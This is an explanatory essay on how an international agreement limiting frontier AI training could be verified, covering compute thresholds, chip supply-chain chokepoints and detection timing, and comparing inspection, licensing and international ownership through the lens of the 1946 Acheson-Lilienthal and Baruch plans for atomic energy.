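# Verifying limits on frontier AI: inspection compared with licensing or owning the sources of computing power

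## What must be verified, and where AI computing power comes from

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. States have verified weapons agreements for decades by counting missiles, weighing uranium and photographing each other's bases from orbit. Researchers are now asking how states could verify an agreement to limit or monitor the most capable AI systems, if they ever reach one. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have drafted one. For example, Aaron Scher and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and require monitoring of AI chips.

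A state that suspects its rival of violating a treaty on frontier AI has a reason to violate it too, so the treaty lasts only as long as each side can find out what the other is doing. One option is an international body that can only inspect. Another is a body, or a group of states, that licenses or owns the few things frontier AI depends on. Comparing these options requires knowing what a violation would look like and where the hardware for it would come from.

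### Training runs and compute thresholds

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very long lists of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which they repeatedly feed data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. Specialised chips do this arithmetic, and the field calls the computing power involved "compute". A frontier training run, one of the largest of its day, uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, with fast links between them so that they can work as one machine. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected that the leading run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, on a computing cluster worth $5.7 billion, and $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster worth $20.6 billion.

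The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

Treaty drafters want to limit dangerous capability, but nobody can measure it well. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally have developers prove a system safe before building it. They settle for limits on compute because the science of AI safety is too immature to support such a rule. Compute is also a practical target because chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity, whereas an algorithm fits in an email and most training data is already public. Earlier work on compute governance describes compute as detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse it to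 someone), quantifiable, and the product of an extremely concentrated supply chain. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) repeats this list in *Artificial Intelligence* and then measures the concentration.

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, who both worked there, calls it a useful but imperfect proxy. Further training after the main run can add capability, and the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve.

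A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10²⁵, and both Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre above 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest figure. Three of the four also set a lower threshold above which a run needs monitoring or a licence. Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a cluster in operations per second. A speed cap is easier to check than a cap on a run's total compute, because counting the chips is almost enough, while checking the total requires a record of what the chips did over time.

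Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. This estimate assumes that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, that a large run gets 40% of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that the chips run day and night without breakdowns. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | On 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
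|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |

These figures are approximate. If the operator gets only 20% of the chips' peak performance, every duration doubles. Training with less precise, and therefore faster, arithmetic can cut durations by about half. In practice, nobody would attempt the runs listed as taking several years, because better chips would arrive first.

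### From lithography machine to data centre

The most advanced chips are made with machines that print circuit patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines. The newest type costs around $400 million and takes more than a year to deliver, according to Mint's *AI's Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?*, and ASML's customers include the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Canon and Nikon tried to build their own EUV machines and gave up, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*. EUV machine production is the clearest case of a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that control of it affects everyone downstream.

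A state without EUV machines can still make AI chips. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines can produce 7-nanometre-generation chips if the manufacturer exposes each wafer several times, though this is slower, costs more and ruins more chips. CTS, a Washington research centre, estimates that Chinese firms hold 343 immersion machines and that China bought roughly 70% of ASML's immersion output in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Russian-language article *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026). Forecasts differ on when China will have its own EUV machines. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) reason from the history of ASML, which has 5,100 suppliers and uses more than 100,000 parts per machine, and they put commercial-scale Chinese EUV in the late 2030s. Xataka expects a Chinese machine before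 2030, though a working machine is not the same as commercial-scale production.

The machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs, which turn silicon wafers into logic dies, the parts of chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia designs most AI chips (Akimitsu puts a single firm's market share at about 86%) but owns no fabs. It sends its designs to contract manufacturers, mainly Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 study and deserves some caution.

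A logic die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data at high speed. Three firms make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so shares change quickly, but the three main suppliers have stayed the same. The most likely new supplier is China's CXMT, which already has 10% of the market for ordinary memory.

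The next step is packaging, which joins the logic and memory dies. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this step at about 90%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, while advanced logic wafers also go into phones, laptops and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. An inspector in a fab would therefore have to pick out the AI wafers from a much larger flow, whereas an inspector at a packaging line would see little except AI chips.

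The supply chain becomes more dispersed after packaging, when contractors mount the chips on boards and build servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. The number of components makes this segment much harder to trace, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and its plants are in Asia, the United States and countries close to the customers, such as Mexico.

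The servers are then installed in data centres, mostly in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their figures come from a catalogue of known AI supercomputers, so the shares are more reliable than the totals. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have hardly any of this capacity, though all of it depends on what they produce.

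Akimitsu compares the concentration of several stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Counterpoint's newer shares would lower the HBM score to about 3,900. Stages further back in the chain are more concentrated, so there are fewer suppliers to oversee.

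### Three tasks for a verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into three tasks, one for each place the chips for a violation could come from. A violator could use chips the verifier already watches, newly made chips, or chips that nobody reported.

Verifiers check how known chips are used at declared sites, which are the data centres and chip plants that a party has reported to the verifying body. The risk at these sites is diversion, in which an operator says it is using its chips to answer customers' questions but uses some of them for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which the operator logs the site's work, the verifier confirms as much of the log as it can, and the operator must then show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 2.9 million H100 chip-days. A site with 100,000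 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so the verifier would have to confirm more than 92% of them to rule out such a run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, it would have to confirm about 21%.

The narrow supply chain makes it easier to keep new chips from going astray. The verifier counts chips at the stages where few firms handle them, then tracks each one to a declared site. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with the supply of EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today, partly because the parties can, as a crude fallback, halt production at a handful of plants if tracking fails. However, they assess only technical feasibility, and stopping TSMC's packaging lines would be an extraordinary political act.

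Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem, because controlling the chokepoints gives no control over hardware that has already left the factory. Epoch AI's data, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them, cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Ten per cent of those would be enough for the 29-day run in the table. Many chips with known owners also have no known location. Epoch had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

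The three jobs depend on one another. If no new chips can be secretly diverted, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when a party joins, and those chips then become outdated. Otherwise, it has to keep searching. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to prioritise tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because many modest sites can be networked to carry out one large run, and chips are easier to track than data centres are to find.

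### Verification capacity and the timing condition

Verification capacity is the chance that an arrangement detects a given violation early enough to act, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. It is a more useful measure than whether an arrangement can detect a violation at all, because almost any arrangement can, given luck and enough years. Assessing it requires estimates of the probability of detection, the delay before detection, and the rate of false alarms.

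Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a body checks 1,000 data centres every month, one of them is cheating, and the check flags a cheater 90% of the time and an honest site 1% of the time. It will produce about ten false alarms a month, so only one alarm in twelve will be real. Each alarm means an accusation or an intrusive visit, and governments will soon stop responding. The body can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it will miss more cheaters or find them later.

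The delay matters relative to breakout time, the time a violator needs from starting a violation to gaining the advantage it seeks. An arrangement works only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Response includes judging the evidence, agreeing on what to do, and doing it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection but don't specify the response, so a favourable finding there covers only detection. If the deadline is missed, the violator can copy a finished model's weights and hide them, after which switching off the data centre no longer helps.

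Suppose a state diverts 100,000 H100s at a declared site to a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors come every 30 days, and the state starts the day after a visit. The run takes 29 days, so it ends before or as the inspectors return, and verification capacity is essentially zero however skilled they are. With 10,000 chips, the run takes 289 days, which gives equally skilled inspectors more chances to catch it. If each visit has an independent 30% chance of exposing the run and the response takes 60 days, seven visits fall early enough for the response to finish before the run does. The chance that at least one of them exposes the run is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%.

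A verifier can improve its odds of stopping a violation in time by detecting and responding to it faster, with continuous monitoring instead of monthly visits and a response agreed beforehand. The agreement can also make a violation take longer, for instance by limiting how many chips may sit in one cluster. But Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips could work together over a network, and twenty of those would have the computing power of the 100,000-chip site, minus whatever they lose to slower connections.

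## Inspection, licensing and ownership defined

How quickly a verifier can detect a violation and respond to it depends partly on its legal rights. An agreement can give a body the right to inspect, license or own a site. A body that only inspects can see what happens there. A licensing body can also permit or refuse it, and an owner runs the site and decides what the machines do.

### Rights to see, to permit and to operate

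Inspection means checking activities that others own and run, without the power to permit or operate them. The best-known inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the rules that the agency drew up in 1965 and extended in 1966 and 1968. Under these rules, inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff to carry out any particular operation. The agency may ask a state to stop building or running a plant only if the agency's governing board explicitly decides to.

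The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its agreements with members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, allows inspectors to examine records, measure nuclear material themselves, check the calibration of instruments and use surveillance equipment. If the state agrees, they can also put seals on containers to reveal tampering. If the agency has inadequate information, it can make special inspections in addition to routine ones.

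The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* similarly forbids inspectors to operate any facility. If they need to see a particular operation, they must ask the plant's representative, who carries out the request "to the extent possible". Under the same rule, an inspector at a data centre could ask the operator to rerun part of a training job, but could not operate the machines.

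Licensing means making an activity unlawful without prior permission, which can carry conditions and be withdrawn. The licensor can demand evidence before the activity starts, but does not run the activity. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state would have to submit the training code, training data and an estimate of the compute. The treaty's technical body could refuse the run solely because it had too little access to the data. An inspector who failed to get the same data could only report that it was missing, and the run would go ahead.

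A licence can also require its holder to give inspectors access. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires licensed plants to give its resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Chemical weapons inspectors have to notify a state before they arrive, and the state then has up to 12 hours to get them to the site. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of licensing, because the NRC is a national regulator backed by domestic law. An international licensor would still need the host state to let its staff in.

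Ownership means holding title to a facility or material and operating it, with no one else legally allowed to do so. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by the US State Department in 1946, proposed an international authority that would own and run the world's uranium mines, its refineries and the plants that make material for bombs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a similar body for AI, which would run the only laboratory allowed to train models above a compute threshold, suggested as 10²⁴ FLOP. This monopoly would leave most computing alone, and companies could still train smaller models on their own chips.

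### What each arrangement makes unlawful

The choice of arrangement also changes what a verifier has to prove. Suppose inspectors come across a company running a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

| Arrangement | Who may run the cluster | What is unlawful | What the verifier must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Anyone | A forbidden use, such as a run above the compute threshold | What the chips have been computing |
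| Licensing | Licence holders | Running the cluster without a licence or against its conditions | That the company has no licence, or that it broke a condition |
| Ownership | The authority alone | Possession by anyone else | That the cluster exists and is not the authority's |

Finding the cluster is enough to prove a violation under ownership, but it proves very little under inspection. The chips could be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and the two look much alike from outside the building. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied heavily on this difference, arguing that detection is easier when "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

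Licensing gives this advantage only against operators without any licence. If the company is licensed to run existing models and inspectors suspect that it is training a new one, they have to find out what the chips are computing, just as they would under inspection. But the licensor can also suspend the licence while it investigates, if the agreement lets it act on suspicion.

An inspection agreement can gain some of the benefit of a possession rule by requiring parties to declare their sites, which makes an undeclared cluster a violation whatever its chips are doing. But a state can declare the cluster late, blame an oversight, and keep it. Under ownership, it would have to hand the cluster over.

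### Arrangements that resemble ownership

Some proposals that sound like international ownership leave somebody else to operate the chips. Custody is the easiest to confuse with ownership, because chips remain national or private property but must stay in guarded or monitored sites. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility declared to the technical body. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, and they could not destroy even broken chips without oversight. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

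These rules amount to a licence to keep and move chips. The technical body would know where the chips were and could refuse to let them leave, but it would not decide what they computed from day to day. If the agreement collapsed, each state would still own its chips. Under the 1946 plan, a state that wanted the plants on its soil would have had to seize them from their legal owner. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described such a seizure as "a clear signal of warlike intent". Legal ownership doesn't physically prevent a seizure, but it makes one harder to explain away.

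*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the version that the United States put to the United Nations, would have let nations run research reactors on nuclear material leased from the international authority, which would still own the material. For AI, an international body could own chips and rent them out. By the definition used here, this counts as ownership only if the body also runs the data centre. If a tenant runs it, the body is a licensor that can also demand its chips back.

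A research project can be jointly owned and operated without preventing anyone else from doing the same work. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, as examples of control through concentrated resources. They argue that no single nation could match ITER because of its cost and complexity. In AI, however, cost is a weak substitute for a prohibition, because several companies can already afford frontier training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a joint project between the United States and its allies that would start as a pilot and only later absorb the remaining projects. Until it had absorbed them and outsiders had accepted a ban, the project would be just another frontier AI developer.

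Governments can also buy shares in a chipmaker or a cloud company. A government with a tenth of the shares might receive dividends and appoint a director, who would see some of the company's internal information. But the managers would still decide which orders to fill and which jobs to run. Even a government with a majority stake counts as the owner here only if it takes over those decisions and the law keeps competitors out.

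A veto over the use of computing power is a licensing power, because its holder can stop a training run but cannot start one, redesign it or have its own staff run it. Two states that each held a veto over the use of a cluster would therefore jointly license whoever ran it.

### National and international licences

A state gains information from the licences it issues. When the United States requires a licence to export AI chips, its officials learn who wants the chips and can attach conditions to the sale, but China learns nothing about American training runs. The licence helps the issuer verify others, while leaving it free to approve whatever its own companies want to do.

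Domestic licences have the same limitation. Belfield describes a regime in which companies first notify their government of frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need prior approval. This could reassure a government that no company was conducting a secret run on its territory. But a foreign government would have to trust the regulator, which would be difficult if it suspected the regulator's own government of the violation.

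An international licence has to bind the states that issue it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored run, wherever it took place, so each country could examine and block the other's runs.

Belfield also proposes a middle course. National regulators would issue the permissions, an International AI Agency would check that each national regime met common standards, and only states with a certified regime could import advanced chips. States could then learn something about each other's regulators without giving an international body power over individual training runs. The threat of losing imports would put less pressure on states whose companies design and manufacture the chips than on states that cannot make them.

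### Borderline cases

The names of institutions can be misleading, so it helps to ask who can start a computation, who can stop it and who only learns about it.

A resident inspector who is posted permanently to a data centre and can order it to shut down has more than an inspector's powers. After a shutdown order, the site cannot lawfully run again until someone lifts the order, so it operates by a permission that the inspector can withdraw. A resident who could only report to a distant council would be an inspector in the strict sense. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further and requires inspectors at the facility to approve a monitored run in writing before it begins. The technical body can later order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so as drafted either country could apparently block an order to pause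 its own run. The draft's licensing power is therefore stronger before a run than during it.

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports, limits or disables the chip's use. For example, a chip might stop working unless it receives a fresh authorisation every 30 days. This mechanism enforces a licence, which is national, though with an unusually long reach, if one state issues the authorisations, and international if an international body does. The buyer owns the chip in both cases.

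Such a chip can shorten the response to a violation, but it does not detect one, because the issuer must still learn of the violation before it can refuse the next authorisation. The time between renewals matters, as does the time between inspections, because a 29-day run could fit between two monthly renewals. With weekly renewals, a violator would complete at most about a quarter of such a run before a refusal took effect. Scher and colleagues think that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state are probably two to five years away, which is one reason their draft relies on declared sites.

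If state A owns and runs a cluster in state B, it is still A's national cluster. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers the equivalent case for chemical facilities. The owner state keeps its duties under the treaty, the host has to help the inspectors, and both receive notice at the same time. If the host has not joined the treaty, the owner must take "all necessary measures" to secure access and, if it fails, show that it took them. B could cut the cluster's electricity or send in the police, which gives it a practical veto, but it becomes a licensor only if A needs its legal permission to run the cluster.

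The hardest case is a cluster that several states own jointly and one member's company runs. The states hold title, but the company's engineers can change what the chips are doing at any time without asking anyone. For verification purposes, the cluster is equivalent to a national one with foreign investors. The other members would need either inspection rights in the contract or their own staff among the operators, with enough authority to refuse a job. *The Baruch Plan* recognised the importance of day-to-day control when it called for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. A passive shareholder might not know what a plant was doing, but an authority that managed the plant would, even without holding title.

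### Combining inspection with control

An agreement can use different arrangements for different parts of the supply chain. It might place the packaging of AI chips under international ownership, license large clusters and only inspect small ones. Even the IAEA's rules contain an element of licensing. According to the NPT Briefing Book, a state may not send safeguarded material abroad until the agency is satisfied about its destination, for instance that the receiving state will also keep it under safeguards.

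Controlling some sites does not reveal what happens at others. A licensor knows who has applied for a licence, and an owner knows what happens at its own plants, but a violator will neither apply for a licence nor use the owner's plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore kept a role for inspection. Its authority would survey the world for uranium and visit the reactors it had licensed, often by sending engineers who would notice anything odd while advising the operators. The report expressed the hope that control of raw materials would make more elaborate inspections unnecessary. Members of the consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would also have to verify one another's enforcement of the ban on rival training runs and, over time, monitor the supply of AI chips.

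The practical comparison is thus between inspection alone and inspection combined with some form of control. Control could help most with known and new chips, because a licensor can refuse a suspicious job and the owner of a packaging plant can decide where its output goes. Under any of the arrangements, inspectors would have to use the same satellites, sales records and informants to find older, hidden chips. However, they would have less to prove under a possession rule once they found a cluster.

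## The 1946 argument that inspection alone cannot work

The best-known argument against relying on inspection dates from 1946. In January of that year, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", that would keep atomic energy peaceful. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare his government's position, and the committee recruited five consultants to work out the details. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

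Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (the Acheson-Lilienthal Report) that they had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. After seven weeks they agreed on a single plan, in which an international authority would own and run every dangerous activity. They arrived at this plan by first studying inspection and deciding that it would fail.

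### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* examined a treaty that would have let each country develop atomic energy as it liked, provided that it promised not to make bombs and admitted international inspectors. The report's unanimous conclusion was that such a treaty offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". The reasons it gave were mainly political and organisational, so better instruments would not have changed the conclusion.

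A reactor that produces heat for a power station also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, from the mine onwards, so an inspector learns very little from finding a reactor. He has to follow the material through every stage of every route from ore to weapon. The consultants thought that no single checkpoint would be reliable enough.

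A country that kept this treaty could still mine uranium, build reactors and train engineers, all of which would bring it closer to a bomb. Its rivals would do the same, and each would wonder what the others intended. The consultants argued that suspicion alone gives a country a reason to start a secret programme, in case the other side already has one. Inspectors would therefore have to restrain a rivalry that the treaty itself sustained, which the consultants called the fatal defect of the proposal.

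They also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated bomb-grade uranium were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity, which made them hard to hide. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but they pointed out that no law of nature required it. An inspector cannot look for a plant that works on a principle he has never heard of, so the controlling body would have to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it. (Gas centrifuges later did the same job with a small fraction of the electricity.)

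According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, able people would not want to be inspectors, because policing and auditing would give them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Elsewhere the consultants compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads, and contrasted them with the talented young people then going into air transport, a growing industry.

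Finally, inspection thorough enough to work would be hard to tolerate. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working, and they would see industrial secrets. Some would be threatened, offered bribes or accused of taking them, and every such incident would become a quarrel between governments. The consultants expected Americans to resent all this as much as anyone.

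These premises vary in strength. The overlap between peaceful and military work followed from physics, while the claims about recruits and resentment were predictions about an organisation that did not exist yet. The figure of 300 has no stated derivation. The consultants also did not estimate how likely inspectors were to catch a violation, or how soon, so their argument gives reasons to expect low verification capacity but does not measure it.

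### What ownership would add

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to remedy this by taking the dangerous activities away from countries altogether. Any uranium mine not run by the authority would then be a violation, whatever the uranium was for. The report called such a mine a "red light" because other countries could act on it without waiting for evidence of misuse. The same applied if a country built a plutonium reactor or interfered with one of the authority's reactors.

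Ownership also addressed the objections about knowledge and staff. An authority that designed reactors and explored for ore would employ people who understood the technology, and could offer them more interesting work than policing. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to study atomic explosives as well, because otherwise it might not recognise a new route to a bomb. It could also make its own operations easy to check by choosing a plant design that simplified the accounts or by not mining an ore deposit that was hard to audit.

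The consultants divided nuclear activities into dangerous ones, which only the authority could carry out, and safe ones, which countries could carry out under licence. They classed uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production as dangerous, and small research reactors as safe, because even a dozen or more such reactors in one country could not produce enough material for a weapon.

Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants proposed to fuel them with "denatured" material, which they believed nobody could use in a bomb without a major effort to purify it. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons, so light supervision would have been enough. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this kind of denaturing does not work, so the line between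 safe and dangerous rested partly on a mistake. The consultants had foreseen that the line would move, and they wanted the international authority to keep re-examining it.

The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system of safeguards, and said their other measures were meant to make the inspectors' job small enough to be practical. If the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to let the authority in. Two members of Acheson's committee, the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, thought an early draft played down inspection too much, and Lilienthal agreed to changes.

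### The Baruch Plan and the talks of 1946 to 1949

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report because he did not want to be a "messenger boy". He changed their plan in several ways before presenting it on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan*, a history that Leneice Wu wrote for Congress in 1972, describes the negotiations.

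Baruch's most contentious change concerned punishment. The consultants had designed a system to warn other countries that a violator was on its way to a bomb, giving them time to decide what to do. Baruch thought this inadequate. He wanted the treaty to specify penalties and to stop the permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed him, apparently because they thought penalties unworkable in the politics of the time. In terms of the timing condition, Baruch was trying to shorten the response, which the consultants had left out. His solution also had a weakness, since the only real penalty for a great power was war, with or without a veto.

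Baruch also weakened the proposal for international ownership of mines. Mining executives had lobbied against it, and a mining engineer on his team doubted that the authority could manage every source of uranium. He therefore proposed international "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that left room for national mines under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. This would have required the Soviet Union to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable.

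The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with proposals in the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and pass their own laws to punish violators. A committee would work out how to check compliance. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. It refused to give them up until safeguards were working, and the Soviet Union doubted that the Americans would ever give them up. The two sides never settled this question.

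Gromyko objected to ownership even more strongly than to the loss of the veto. According to Wu, he called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because an authority that owned and managed plants would interfere in each country's internal affairs. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the Baruch Plan as an international trust controlled by American financial and industrial monopolies. He accepted inspection only as a supplement to a ban. He answered the objection that a country might break the ban by saying that the same was true of any treaty. This does not address the consultants' point that a violation could go unnoticed until it was too late.

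The Soviet Union was hardly more willing to accept strong inspection. It would allow periodic visits to declared plants but refused to host permanently stationed inspectors. Its proposals offered almost nothing on undeclared plants, where a careful violator would most likely work.

In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not act on the plan without Soviet consent, so in practice it had no chance of being adopted. The commission elaborated the plan in a second report in 1947 and admitted deadlock in a third in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

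This failure is weak evidence about the merits of ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway, because relations between the two powers were collapsing for other reasons and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. But the talks do undermine the consultants' hope that an international owner would remove national rivalry from atomic energy, since the two powers carried their rivalry into the argument over who would control the owner.

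### Testing the premises on AI

Permitted and forbidden work overlap more in AI than they did in atomic energy. A country that diverted plutonium still had to build a bomb with it, and the consultants listed that step separately as something a verifier could watch for. AI has no equivalent final stage. The chips that run a model for customers can also train a new one, and a model trained for business may itself be what the treaty forbids. Inspectors therefore have fewer chances to catch a violation after the computation has finished. They do have one advantage over their 1946 counterparts, because computers can keep detailed records of what they do.

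The premise about rivalry also applies to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rivalry may be more severe in AI, since a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, while nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Companies also compete, and they might conceal a training run for profit without any hostile intent. However, Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers know more about each other now than in 1946, which should reduce groundless suspicion.

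Inspectors of AI could fall behind the field, but secrecy made that danger worse in 1946. Most of what an inspector needed to know about enrichment was classified, but AI research is more public and more international. An inspectorate could follow much of it by reading papers and experimenting on a modest cluster. It would have more trouble with methods that companies keep secret, such as a way to train across many small sites with little loss of speed. Inspectors who didn't know about such a method might keep watching the largest data centres while the violation took place elsewhere. An owner that trained frontier models itself would be less likely to miss the method, but it would also be producing the systems that the agreement is meant to restrain. The consultants accepted a similar trade-off when they asked their authority to study bombs.

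Pay makes recruitment harder than the consultants imagined. An IAEA inspector earns very roughly $100,000 a year after tax. Leading AI companies advertise salaries of $300,000 or more before tax for research engineers, which after tax is perhaps twice the inspector's pay, and they usually add shares that can be worth more than the salary. Some people would take the lower pay for work they believed in, but the gap suggests that an inspectorate would struggle to hire the people best able to recognise a disguised training run, and would lose many of those it trained.

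Ownership might not solve this problem. An inspectorate might manage with a few hundred specialists, some on loan from governments, but an authority that ran the world's frontier AI work would have to staff an entire laboratory and its data centres. Its main advantage would be its monopoly, because once no company could lawfully do the same work, the authority would no longer have to match the salaries companies had paid.

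Inspecting data centres would intrude in a different way. A data centre needs few people to run it, and instruments could do much of the checking, so the figure of 300 inspectors per plant, which would mean 300,000 inspectors for 1,000 data centres, does not apply. But the secrets at stake are more valuable. To learn what a cluster is computing, an inspector may need access to training code, customers' data or the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a dishonest inspector could copy the weights. Companies and governments would therefore have good reason to resist inspection even if they were obeying the limits.

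### Why possession of AI chips is harder to outlaw

AI proposals most need to reproduce the red light from the 1946 argument, and conditions at first seem favourable. The consultants based their plan on the belief that uranium was indispensable and that rich deposits occurred only in special geological settings. Advanced AI chips likewise come from very few suppliers.

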